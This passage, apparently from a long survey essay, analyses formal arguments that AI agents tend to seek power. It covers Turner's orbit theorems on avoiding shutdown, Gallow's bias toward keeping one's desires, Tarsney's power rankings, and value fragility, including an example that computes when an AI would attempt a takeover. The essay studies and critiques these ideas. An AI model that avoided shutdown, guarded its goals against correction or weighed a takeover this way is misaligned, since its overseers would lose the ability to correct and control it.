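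A "setting" can also be the reward function that developers give to a training algorithm. Turner and Tadepalli consider Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. An older algorithm called DQN can't train an agent to leave the first room, however the items are rewarded, so developers can't retarget it to outcomes outside that room. They can retarget an algorithm that explores well enough. If it trains an agent to stay in the room because a key there is worth more than a sword outside, swapping the two values will make the agent leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will be more retargetable, and that most reward settings will then produce agents that seek power in the real world.

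In this use of the theorem, "most" ranges instead over the rewards that developers could use in training, and developers don't choose among them at random. If they can retarget an algorithm from shutdown to a million other outcomes by changing the reward, they can also retarget it back to shutdown. A large n makes settings that lead to shutdown rare within an orbit without making them hard to choose. Turner and colleagues thought it might still be hard for designers to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

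### From counts to measures

The theorems compare how many reward functions favor each side within one orbit at a time. Across the whole space of reward functions, equally many favor each side, so extending the comparison to that space requires a measure rather than a count.

A permutation-symmetric measure is enough. Draw a reward function from it, and then shuffle the rewards among the states at random. By symmetry, the shuffle doesn't change the probability of any set of functions. But the shuffled function is equally likely to be any member of the orbit we started in, and in that orbit at least n times as many members favor staying on as favor shutdown. Averaging over all orbits gives

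P(favors staying on) ≥ n × P(favors shutdown)

so staying on gets at least n/(n + 1) of the strict preferences. This is a guarantee of two thirds for two alternatives and 99.9999% for a million. It leaves out ties, which could have most of the weight or even all of it. In the basic theorem n is 1, and the guarantee is only half, which falls just short of the measure reading.

Without symmetry, counting the members of an orbit doesn't show which outcome gets more weight. If one member favors shutdown and a million favor staying on, a measure can put all its weight on the one. With partial symmetry, where no member of an orbit has more than k times the weight of another, staying on gets at least n/k times the weight of shutdown. If n = 1, any bias could reverse the majority.

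The theorems don't establish the genericity reading either, however large n is. If an AI that maximizes average reward gets at least 0.1 more in shutdown than in any other state, it will still prefer shutdown if each reward changes by less than 0.05, so the exceptions contain an open region.

### What the reward function scores

The size of n depends on what we allow goals to be about. Turner illustrates this with an AI that sees four black or white pixels and flips one at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies" and can no longer affect what it sees. Suppose the alternative is to start with the second pixel and stay alive.

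| What the goal scores | Options after dying | Options after surviving | Survival's share of strict preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image, and whether the AI is alive | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹ | All but about one in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The whole sequence of images and actions | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Exactly 1/2 |

In the last row, the dead AI can still choose which buttons to press, although they do nothing. A goal that scores actions can value one pattern of useless presses over another, so dying no longer reduces the AI's options. The environment is the same in all three rows, but the majority of goals favoring survival is modest, overwhelming or absent depending on the row. A defender of the argument could reply that people rarely want an AI to press buttons in a particular pattern for its own sake. That is a good reason to ignore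 the last row, but it relies on knowing which goals are likely.

### A simplicity prior

In an online discussion, one reader asked whether the theorems would still hold under a more realistic distribution, such as one that favors goals with short descriptions. A commenter first argued that the outcome would be much the same. For every reward function that doesn't favor power-seeking, there are N others that do, and we can describe each as the original function plus a permutation. If a permutation adds only a small, constant number of bits, the N functions together should have more weight than the original.

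The argument fails at the constant, because specifying one of N permutations generally takes about log₂ N bits, and each additional bit halves the weight. Together, the N permuted functions therefore have about N × 2^(−log₂ N) = 1 times the weight of the original, so their greater number gives them no advantage. For example, suppose a goal that favors shutdown takes 10 bits to describe, and each of a million alternatives takes those 10 bits plus 20 more to identify the permutation. The shutdown goal then has a weight of 1/1,024, and the million alternatives have a total weight of about 1/1,074.

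The commenter accepted this and made a weaker claim instead, that power-seeking would be at worst a little less likely than the alternative. But the description also needs a program that represents the environment and checks which permutations qualify. The objector estimated that this would take far more than 100 bits, which would reduce the guaranteed weight of the power-seeking functions to less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's. The commenter then withdrew the claim.

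This doesn't show that simple goals tend to favor shutdown. As the objector acknowledged, many power-seeking goals may have much shorter descriptions than the ones in this construction. "Make as many paperclips as possible," for example, is short and doesn't refer to a permuted version of another goal. But whether power-seeking goals have shorter descriptions depends on the particular goals and the language used to describe them, and the orbit count doesn't establish that they do.

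### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar try to take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training gives the agent a reward function, which may differ from the one developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behavior in the training states was optimal. In the game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end both belong to this set.

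Suppose the agent enters a new state from which it can't return to any training state, and shutdown is one of its options. The rewards of states it never visited had no effect during training, so we can permute them and still have a training-compatible goal. If shutdown is optimal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes avoiding shutdown optimal. With n suitable states, Krakovna and Kramar conclude that avoiding shutdown is optimal for n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. A state is suitable if the agent's discounted number of visits to it can exceed 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this includes any state that the agent can reach within 459 steps and then stay in.

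Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a prediction by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly from the set. Symmetry among the unvisited states would be enough, by the argument above, but even that is a strong assumption, because it means that nothing the agent learned in training affects which new states it values. The result also requires shutdown to be one of the unvisited states, so it doesn't cover an AI that developers have trained to accept shutdown.

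The result in this model also depends heavily on two other assumptions. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly, and no reward is negative. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can move directly to shutdown, B or C. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, staying on is better for 99.997% of reward functions. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying on incurs a penalty at every step, and shutdown is better for about 99% of them. In Turner and colleagues' model, where the agent collects the shutdown reward forever, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which option is better.

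Turner objected that the uniform draw had already failed in a case he had studied. Researchers had trained a network to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to go toward the top right and sometimes toward the cheese. Most reward functions that fit the training are arbitrary in new mazes and favor neither, so a uniform draw makes this behavior very improbable. One of the paper's two authors replied that their assumptions were meant to predict power-seeking, not behavior in general, and that an agent with the motivations Turner described would probably seek some power too. That may be true, but the n/(n + 1) bound doesn't support it. The claim rests on the informal argument for instrumental convergence.

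### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad directs his criticism at the 2021 theorems but expects much of it to apply to their successors. His first objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the case for catastrophe needs agents that are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity, whereas the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. In the theorems, "power" also means only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want more of it in order to save the whales. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they do not prove it.

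A defender can reply that the theorems apply to any choice between a smaller and a larger set of outcomes. If taking control from humans let an AI choose among a thousand times as many final outcomes, the same count would favor taking control by a thousand to one. The mathematics is correct, but someone has to show that the choice to take control has this structure. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. The objection therefore succeeds against the existing proofs, although a theorem with a richer model might answer it.

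Thorstad's second objection uses Dreamland, the inescapable network of harmless states. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. Thorstad argues that if real agents would enter it, developers could remove the threat by building one. If agents wouldn't, because they would treat all of its states as much the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict what agents do, including in the earlier case where shutdown was the single state.

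A good answer to the first half of the dilemma is that, in practice, it would be hard to build a Dreamland with more states than the world around it. A Dreamland inside a computer with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states. An AI that stays outside and controls that computer plus ten more bits can choose among 2¹¹⁰ states, or 1,024 times as many. For the second half, a defender could count only differences that an AI is likely to care about, treating a million ways of counting sheep as a single outcome but not a million ways of rearranging the world. This seems reasonable, but it gives up the symmetry between states. The prediction then depends on a judgment, made without the theorem, about which differences matter to AIs.

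Thorstad's third objection is that permuted values are motivationally inert. An agent acts on the values it has, even if most permutations of them would favor something else. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. It isn't plausible that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped the two numbers. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of permutations that favor a crime but barely changes the chance that he would commit one.

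The best reply is that an AI's training may be much less reliable than a human upbringing. The agent in the coin game did end up valuing the wrong thing, and nobody noticed until the coin was moved. But the coin had always been at the end of the level, so the rewards in training couldn't distinguish the two goals. Helping and robbing rarely coincide, so rewarding helping and penalizing robbing would distinguish them. Errors like the one in the game suggest that some swaps are likely and others are not, while the orbit gives all of them equal weight. Thorstad is right that the count can't show what an agent will probably value, but his own expectation that a superintelligence would learn to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity needs separate evidence about training.

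### Turner's later view

Turner has since become a critic of his own theorems. When he discussed them on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he already took them as a reason to doubt that developers should build AIs to maximize an objective at all. The 2022 paper has a footnote warning that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce networks that are best understood as optimizing their reward.

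In May 2023, he added a note to his essay about the theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that reward functions aren't goals, real policies aren't optimal, and reward usually serves to adjust a network's parameters. Elsewhere he wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on this work and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers. He is less critical of the 2022 paper, which doesn't assume optimal policies. He thinks it is informative about the default incentives of agents that choose based on outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to.

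None of this affects the proofs. A defender can drop the word "reward" and let the same functions represent whatever a trained network values, as Krakovna and Kramar do. In the debate about their paper, another commenter pointed out that a network can behave as if it maximized some function without containing one. Turner agreed that we can nearly always find such a function after watching a network behave, but he doubted that assuming one in advance helps predict what the network will do in a new situation.

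## Theorems about randomly drawn desires

Most of the theorems about reward functions assume an agent that collects rewards as it moves from state to state. Two philosophers have tried to do without that assumption. They draw an agent's desires at random and ask what we can predict about its choices if it maximizes expected utility. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds three tendencies, only one of which is on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Tarsney proves that almost every goal favors more power, but we can rarely use his definition of power to tell which of two real options offers more of it.

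### How Gallow draws desires

Gallow uses utility functions over finitely many worlds, which are complete ways things could turn out. He calls it a fair concern that training an AI for a task might make it want to do that task. But he assumes for the sake of argument that its desires are random, and asks whether catastrophe would then be likely.

In his random draw, every world's utility has the same average μ and is equally likely to be a given amount above or below it. The utilities of different worlds are independent, so knowing how much an AI likes some worlds doesn't help predict how much it likes the rest. A choice counts as convergent if an agent with n options picks it with a probability above 1/n. With ten options, 11% is enough, so an option can be convergent even if desires that favor something else have 89% of the probability.

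Gallow also assumes that a world includes the agent's own choice, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. He calls such decisions "grand world" decisions. He makes this assumption because an AI that loves calculating digits of pi might dislike taking a break to seize resources, and a model of its desires should allow for that.

His central theorem is that for any two acts with different expected consequences, a random agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The proof reflects desires around μ, so that a world with utility μ + x now has utility μ − x. If an agent prefers the first act, an agent with the reflected desires prefers the second. Every set of desires is as probable as the set of its reflections, so the two preferences are equally likely.

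In a one-off decision, no act has a probability above 1/2 of being best, because an act must beat every alternative to be best, and it beats any particular one only half the time. "Most desires favor this act", read as a claim about measure, is therefore false for every act in every such decision. Gallow also proves that the agent chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of acts. This minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

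### Three biases

The first bias is toward acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averaging over many worlds usually gives a result close to μ. Acts with uncertain results are therefore less likely to be the best option, and also less likely to be the worst. If the utilities have the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an act leads to the possible worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility has a standard deviation of

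σ√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ if the act has a certain result and about 0.71σ if it is a coin toss between two worlds. Given one certain act and two such coin tosses, the agent picks the certain act about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. If each uncertain act could instead lead to any of 100 equally likely worlds, the figure rises to 48%, close to its limit of 50%.

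The second bias is toward keeping one's desires. Suppose an AI can either keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires lets it pick the better of two worlds, while changing them gives it a third world, in which it has new desires and chooses a. If the utilities of the three worlds are identically distributed, keeping its desires is better two times in three. Gallow expects a similar advantage in many other decisions, but not in all. For example, an AI might want only to press the left button as often as possible, when pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. Changing its desires is then the best way to satisfy its present ones.

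*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the idea that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take a required means to any goal it has. This is plausible for agents that simply stop wanting something. In Gallow's example, however, the AI evaluates changing its desires while it still has the old ones, and under expected utility theory it should use those old desires to evaluate the change. The objection therefore challenges how Gallow applies the theory, not his calculation.

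The third bias is toward having more choices later. Suppose an AI sees a different prize on each of ten days and can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If all prizes are equally likely to be its favorite, it waits on the first day nine times in ten. This is true of both kinds of agent Gallow considers, one that chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it and one that predicts what its later self will choose. The limit of 1/2 doesn't apply to a first step, because many plans can begin with the same step. Keeping two choices open instead of one gives the same two-thirds majority as staying on in the shutdown example.

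### Why there is no general bias toward survival or resources

Besides goal preservation, Bostrom's list contains self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Gallow finds no general bias toward any of these four. Cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance, because an AI may not be able to foresee what it will choose afterward. New technology with unpredictable results also seems to leave more to chance.

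A preference for more choices also isn't a preference for survival. Suppose an AI can stop at once and certainly survive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the first round, it can stop or play a second and final one. Two of its three plans start with playing. If the utilities of the five possible endings are independent and have the same normal distribution, playing the first round is better than stopping at once about 64% of the time. This is a simplified version of Gallow's example, in which the agent faces the same choice again whenever it survives.

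The biases also don't clearly favor getting rid of humans. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them could depend on how they respond, which would leave a lot to chance. Eliminating people might also leave the AI with fewer choices. Even if a real bias favors an act, the act can still be improbable. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

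Some people told Gallow that power would cost a superintelligence so little that it would pursue power anyway. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about its desires. His reply works if desires are drawn purely at random, because an AI could then hate acquiring resources as easily as love it. It is less persuasive when the costs are time or the risk of failure, because greater ability could reduce those for many different goals.

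Thorstad concludes that the case for dangerous power-seeking needs more substantive assumptions about the nature and motivations of the agents, including technical assumptions about how developers build them.

### Gillen's objection

Gallow posted an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, online and invited comments. Jeremy Gillen objected that none of its models include actions like those on Bostrom's list, which put an agent in a better position to act later. He imagined an AI that can either make a million small changes to the world, or spend its first step improving its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. Under the theorem, when two complete plans are compared, each is equally likely to be preferred. This doesn't establish how often the best of all plans begins with improving technology, and Gillen thought that nearly all of the best plans could begin that way.

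Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision, not about a particular model. He saw two competing biases in Gillen's case. More plans may begin with a step that opens up further choices, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. Gillen answered that making the environment fully predictable and offering the same number of actions with or without the technology would remove both biases, and that larger changes would still have an advantage.

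Whether it remains depends on the distribution of desires. Suppose an AI has ten steps in which to change a number. It can raise or lower the number by 1 per step, or use the first step to get a tool that changes it by 10 per step. If the AI wants the number to be as high as possible, the tool lets it raise the number by 90 instead of 10, and the tool is just as useful if it wants the number as low as possible. But suppose its utilities for complete histories are independent and identically distributed, and every step offers three actions whether or not it has the tool. Then exactly a third of all plans begin with getting the tool, and every plan is equally likely to be the best. The probability that the best plan begins with getting the tool is therefore 1/3, so getting the tool isn't convergent even by Gallow's lenient standard.

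Gillen proposed drawing utilities from a Gaussian process, a kind of random function that can give similar values to similar worlds. Another commenter agreed that independent draws are very unrealistic because they ignore similarities between worlds. Gallow asked critics of his distribution which one they would use instead, and a smooth random function is a reasonable answer. But choosing one requires a judgment about which worlds an AI will treat as similar, which is more than we can justify if we know nothing about the AI's desires. Gillen is right that the theorem about pairs of plans doesn't rule out instrumental convergence, but showing that it occurs still requires an assumption about how desires are distributed.

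### Tarsney's three grades of convergence

Tarsney represents a decision as a tree that branches at choices and chance events. Each path through the tree ends in one of finitely many outcomes, and he assumes there are at least three. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. If there are three outcomes, we can draw every possible lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner is a lottery in which one outcome is certain, and each option gives the agent access to some region of the triangle.

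His random utilities have to be symmetric and regular, as defined earlier, but they don't have to be independent. He also assumes they are "almost surely non-uniform", meaning that a utility function has zero probability of giving every outcome the same value. An agent with such a function would have no preferences, so he thinks it would hardly count as an agent. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

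A way of ranking options is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked of two options as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to pick the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent always picks it with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. A ranking can be strictly convergent even if the agent picks the higher option with probability barely above one half.

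### Having more lotteries to choose from

Tarsney first defines power by inclusion, so that one option gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. His Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

The proof first shows that no goal makes the smaller set of lotteries better, since an agent with more lotteries can still pick its old favorite. Because the agent can randomize between strategies, the smaller set has no dents or holes, so a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more outcomes) can separate it from any lottery found only in the larger set. Some utility function therefore ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller set. Changing the function slightly preserves this ranking, so the goals that make the larger set strictly better include an open region. Regularity gives this region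 positive probability.

That region can be very small. Suppose one option lets an AI choose any of 999 outcomes, and the other offers the same outcomes plus one more. If each outcome is equally likely to be the AI's favorite, only 0.1% of the weight is on goals that strictly prefer the larger set. The rest is on indifferent goals, many of which lie in open regions, so strictly preferring more power is not generic. With random tie-breaking, the AI picks the larger set with probability 0.5005. If an agent has to give up anything to get the extra option, it will decline whenever it is indifferent, and about 99.9% of the weight will be on goals that favor less power.

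### Expanding in every direction

Under Tarsney's more demanding definition, option A gives more power than option B if every lottery available under B lies strictly inside the region of lotteries available under A. His Proposition 2 is that this ranking is absolutely convergent.

Suppose an AI can raise the probability of any one of three outcomes to 0.5, leaving the others at 0.25 each. With more computing power, it could raise the probability to 0.8 and leave the others at 0.1 each. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its best expected utility rises from 0.625 to 0.85. The proof works the same way for any goal that doesn't value all outcomes equally. The set of lotteries the AI can achieve with more computing power extends beyond the original set in every direction. The AI can therefore take the best lottery in the original set and move a little probability from a worse outcome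 to a better one. The result is better than any lottery it could achieve before.

The only exceptions are the uniform utility functions, which form a line through the cube of goals. A line has no volume, and the goals outside it form an open dense set, so the preference for more power holds for most goals under the measure and genericity readings. It also holds under the typicality reading, and the result doesn't depend on a controversial choice of measure. The proof uses neither symmetry nor regularity, and it applies to the distribution that training produces, provided that training almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

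On the cardinality reading, the claim that more utility functions favor power than not is false, because the uniform functions form a line, and a line contains as many points as a cube. But the uniform functions all describe having no preferences. If we count them as one goal, there is only one exception among infinitely many goals.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness uninteresting. If power means being able to pursue your ends with no downside, then it is useful by definition, just as birthday candles with no downside are never a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents will take risks. The AI in the example would accept up to about a 26% chance of its worst outcome in exchange for the extra computing power. But interiority alone guarantees only that it would accept some risk. If the computing power raised the probability from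 0.5 to just 0.502, an agent with any goal that isn't uniform would still prefer to have it, but the same AI would accept a risk of only about 0.24%.

### Why real options are rarely ranked

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank an agent's options. He compares them to infinitely repeated games, which don't exist, though studying them can still help us understand real games.

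Interiority fails whenever the weaker option lets an agent rule out even one outcome, because a lottery that gives an outcome zero probability lies on the boundary of the triangle. In the shutdown example, shutting down leads to A for certain, which is a corner. Inclusion also fails, because staying on can lead only to B or C. Tarsney argues that, with some idealization, survival satisfies inclusion because an agent that survives can do nothing and get the same lottery it would have had if someone had destroyed it. But this assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it is still running.

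In Gallow's grand world decisions, two options never lead to the same world, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between them. This largely explains why he and Tarsney disagree about cognitive enhancement. For Tarsney, an agent that gains free information can always ignore it, so it can still choose any lottery it could choose before. For Gallow, ignoring information and never having had it lead to different worlds, and an agent could prefer either.

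Tarsney acknowledges that if agents can have preferences about their own actions, including an aversion to seeking power, no ranking is absolutely convergent. He suggests that an agent might still be more likely than not to seek power, because someone who doesn't know its preferences should consider an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. That would be enough for weak or strict convergence, but he leaves the question open.

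To rank more options, he also lets us relabel outcomes before comparing two sets. Relabeled inclusion is only weakly convergent, as his counterexample shows. One option gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the second option has more power in this sense. But an agent prefers the first option if it likes the first outcome more than the second, and prefers the second option if it likes the second outcome more. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to choose the second option. Relabeled interiority is strictly convergent.

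| How one option exceeds another | Convergence | Goals that strictly prefer the option with more power |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Strict | At least a small open region, and no goals prefer the other |
| Interiority | Absolute | All that aren't uniform |
| Relabeled inclusion | Weak | At least as much weight as those that prefer the other |
| Relabeled interiority | Strict | More weight than those that prefer the other |

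### No ranking covers every choice

Even the relabeled versions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair (Proposition 5). His proof compares two kinds of power over ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The other option lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. The table gives the best expected utility under each option, or the share of goals that favor it.

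| The agent's utilities | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for nine outcomes, 0 for the other | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the others | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | Better for about 11% of goals | Better for about 89% of goals |

An agent with only one bad outcome prefers to rule that outcome out, while an agent with only one good outcome prefers to boost it. Either type can come from a symmetric distribution if each outcome is equally likely to be the exception. Drawing from the whole cube one time in a hundred makes the distribution regular. A random agent then rules out an outcome more than 99% of the time in the first case and boosts one more than 99% of the time in the second. So whichever of these two options a ranking puts higher, one of the distributions makes agents very likely to choose the other.

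The same problem affects any numerical measure of power. Tarsney considers a measure that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give that set. This gives every option a score, but a random agent isn't always more likely to choose the option with the higher score. To predict its choice between the two kinds of power, we need to know more about how its utilities are distributed than that the distribution treats all outcomes alike.

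### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no option can have a higher expected utility than absolute power, so he finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes only gradually as the available lotteries change.

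Suppose near-absolute power would let an AI give any one of the ten outcomes a probability of 0.99, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine. If the AI is hard to please and could otherwise only raise an outcome's probability to 1/4, it would accept up to about a 75% chance of ending up with something worthless to gain that power. But if it is easy to please and can already rule out its one bad outcome, it would turn the power down even if there were no penalty for seeking it, because a small chance of the bad outcome would remain. Tarsney allows for such cases, since he expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the penalty is very large.

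He contrasts this with a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, and seeking power is risky and can rule out a quiet private life. In such a world, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what AIs will do. To assess catastrophic risk, he would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure is costly. Answering that requires a well-motivated distribution over the agent's goals, which his theorems don't provide.

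An agent can also have absolute power in Tarsney's sense without having disempowered anyone. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the question of when seeking power means taking it from others to future work.

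## Value fragility and near-miss goals

Gallow and Tarsney model an AI's desires as drawn at random, but developers have particular goals in mind. If they try to give an AI human values and fail, it may end up with a near-miss goal, one that differs only slightly from the intended goal under some stated notion of distance. The value fragility argument is about what a powerful AI would do with such a goal.

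### Yudkowsky's thesis

The argument comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He writes that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits the details of human morality. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine, but he thinks only something like human values would produce one, because people value variety and most possible minds don't.

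Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom replays one experience forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third, which doesn't value conscious experience, might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether this is possible.

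Yudkowsky concludes that more than one possible "single blow" would destroy all value, though not every blow would. This is an existential claim about near misses, in the logical sense that some of them would destroy all value. He also makes a claim about "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers", which he expects to explore for a while and then repeat the best option they have found. Hardly any possible maximizers have goals close to human values, so this second claim could be true even if most near misses behaved differently.

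*In Praise of Boredom*, which Yudkowsky also wrote in 2009, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thinks losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value, but that people might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only these three. If human values had 100 parts and only these three were indispensable, deleting a single part would be disastrous in three of the 100 possible cases.

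### Carlsmith's definition

In 2024, Carlsmith proposed a more general definition. Suppose two agents, A and B, would have slightly different values after careful reflection. Value is fragile if we should expect a future that A optimizes very intensely to be quite low in value according to B. Neither agent has to be an AI, so if value is fragile in this sense, people whose values differ slightly should also worry about each other's ideal futures.

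Carlsmith thinks the intensity of optimization matters. Paperclips are a misleading example because a paperclip maximizer's values are very different from ours, and even a mild preference for paperclips would do little for people. An AI with a slightly odd idea of what it means to be helpful, harmless and honest would probably behave much like one with the right idea, unless it searched for extreme ways to satisfy its own idea.

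He also separates three questions that people use fragility to answer. The most direct is what a superintelligence would do with the world after taking it over. Fragility is a reason to expect a worthless result even if the AI's values were close to ours.

If an AI could take over very easily and in many ways, fragility has little bearing on whether it would try. An AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a world run by people might still take over for the remaining 1%.

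If a takeover could fail, fragility matters again, but it now concerns how much the AI would value a future that people had optimized. If the AI would consider that future nearly worthless, it has little to lose by attempting a takeover.

### Four claims about near misses

"Value is fragile" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Some near-miss goal is disastrous | One example |
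| There is a disastrous goal at every distance from the intended one, however small | A way to construct one for any given distance |
| A substantial share of near-miss goals are disastrous | A measure over near misses and an estimate of the share |
| Almost all near-miss goals are disastrous | A measure over near misses and a proof that the exceptions have no weight |

If Yudkowsky is right about his examples, they show that at least one near-miss goal is disastrous. They don't show that disastrous goals exist arbitrarily close to human values, because removing boredom altogether is a change of a fixed size. To predict that a trained AI with roughly human values would ruin the future, we need one of the last two claims, with near-miss goals weighted by how likely training is to produce them. A substantial share of disastrous near misses under that weighting is enough to justify serious concern.

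### A product of ten values

A small model shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose people care about ten things, such as friendship, freedom and novelty, and have a fixed budget to spend on them. The shares x₁ to x₁₀ add up to 1, and the value of the future is their product:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀

The best split gives each of the ten things a tenth of the budget. If any of them gets nothing, the future is worthless, however much there is of the others.

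Suppose an AI controls the budget and maximizes a similar product in which each share has an exponent, x₁^w₁ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀. At the AI's optimum, moving a little of the budget from one thing to another makes no difference, so wᵢ/xᵢ is the same for all ten things and each gets a share proportional to its exponent. In people's own goal, all ten exponents equal 1.

Deleting any one of the ten factors means setting its exponent to 0. The AI then spends nothing on that factor, which makes V zero, so all ten possible deletions are disastrous.

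Shifting the exponents has a much smaller effect. If five are 1.1 and five are 0.9, the AI spends 11% of the budget on each of the first five things and 9% on each of the others. The future then has (1.1 × 0.9)⁵, or about 95%, of its possible value. This is the largest possible loss when every exponent is within 0.1 of the correct value. Halving the errors reduces the loss from about 5% to about 1%.

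If we draw the exponents from any continuous distribution, the probability that one of them is exactly 0 is zero, so almost no near miss drops anything. Every near miss is disastrous if we instead count deletions.

But an AI can lose nearly all of the future's value even if its goal leaves nothing out. If one exponent is 0.01 and the rest are 1, the future keeps only about 3% of its value. Suppose instead that the ten exponents add up to 10, and that all ways of dividing this total among them are equally likely. The future then keeps an average of 10¹⁰ × 9!/19!, or about 3%, of its value. At most 6% of the goals can keep half or more, because otherwise the average would be above 3%. So most reweightings are disastrous if large errors are as likely as small ones, but none are if the errors stay below 10%.

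The loss also grows with the number of things people value. With 1,000 factors instead of ten, and exponents split between 1.1 and 0.9 as before, the future keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its value, or less than 1%. If human values are a product of very many factors, small errors in each can combine to destroy almost all of the value.

The product form is also an assumption. If the value of the future were the sum of the square roots of the ten shares, an AI that ignored one thing would still achieve √0.9, or about 95%, of the possible value. Leaving out a value is disastrous only if having more of the others can't make up for it. It seems plausible that the other values couldn't make up for a lack of consciousness, but this seems less plausible for a sense of humor.

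The model also supports Carlsmith's point about intensity. Suppose the budget starts evenly divided and the AI's goal leaves out one factor. If the AI moves the budget halfway from the even split to its own optimum, about 81% of the future's value remains. At nine tenths of the way, about 24% remains, and what remains is lost over the final tenth.

Fragility can also be asymmetric. People would get nothing from the favorite split of the AI that leaves out one factor. By its own standards, that AI would still get 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its best possible result from the even split that people prefer. If a failed takeover is worth 0 to the AI, it should attempt one only if the chance of success is above about 39%. With exponents of 1.1 and 0.9, the threshold would be about 95%. The reason Carlsmith gives for an AI to risk a takeover is therefore weaker here than the human reason to fear one.

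### Fragile under which changes?

The AI researcher Katja Grace challenged the argument by asking how fragile value is. She pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples of slightly different values are quite specific, since each removes a whole component. She also compared values to human faces, which machine learning systems learn to imitate well without anyone writing down a definition. An AI might learn human values closely enough in the same way.

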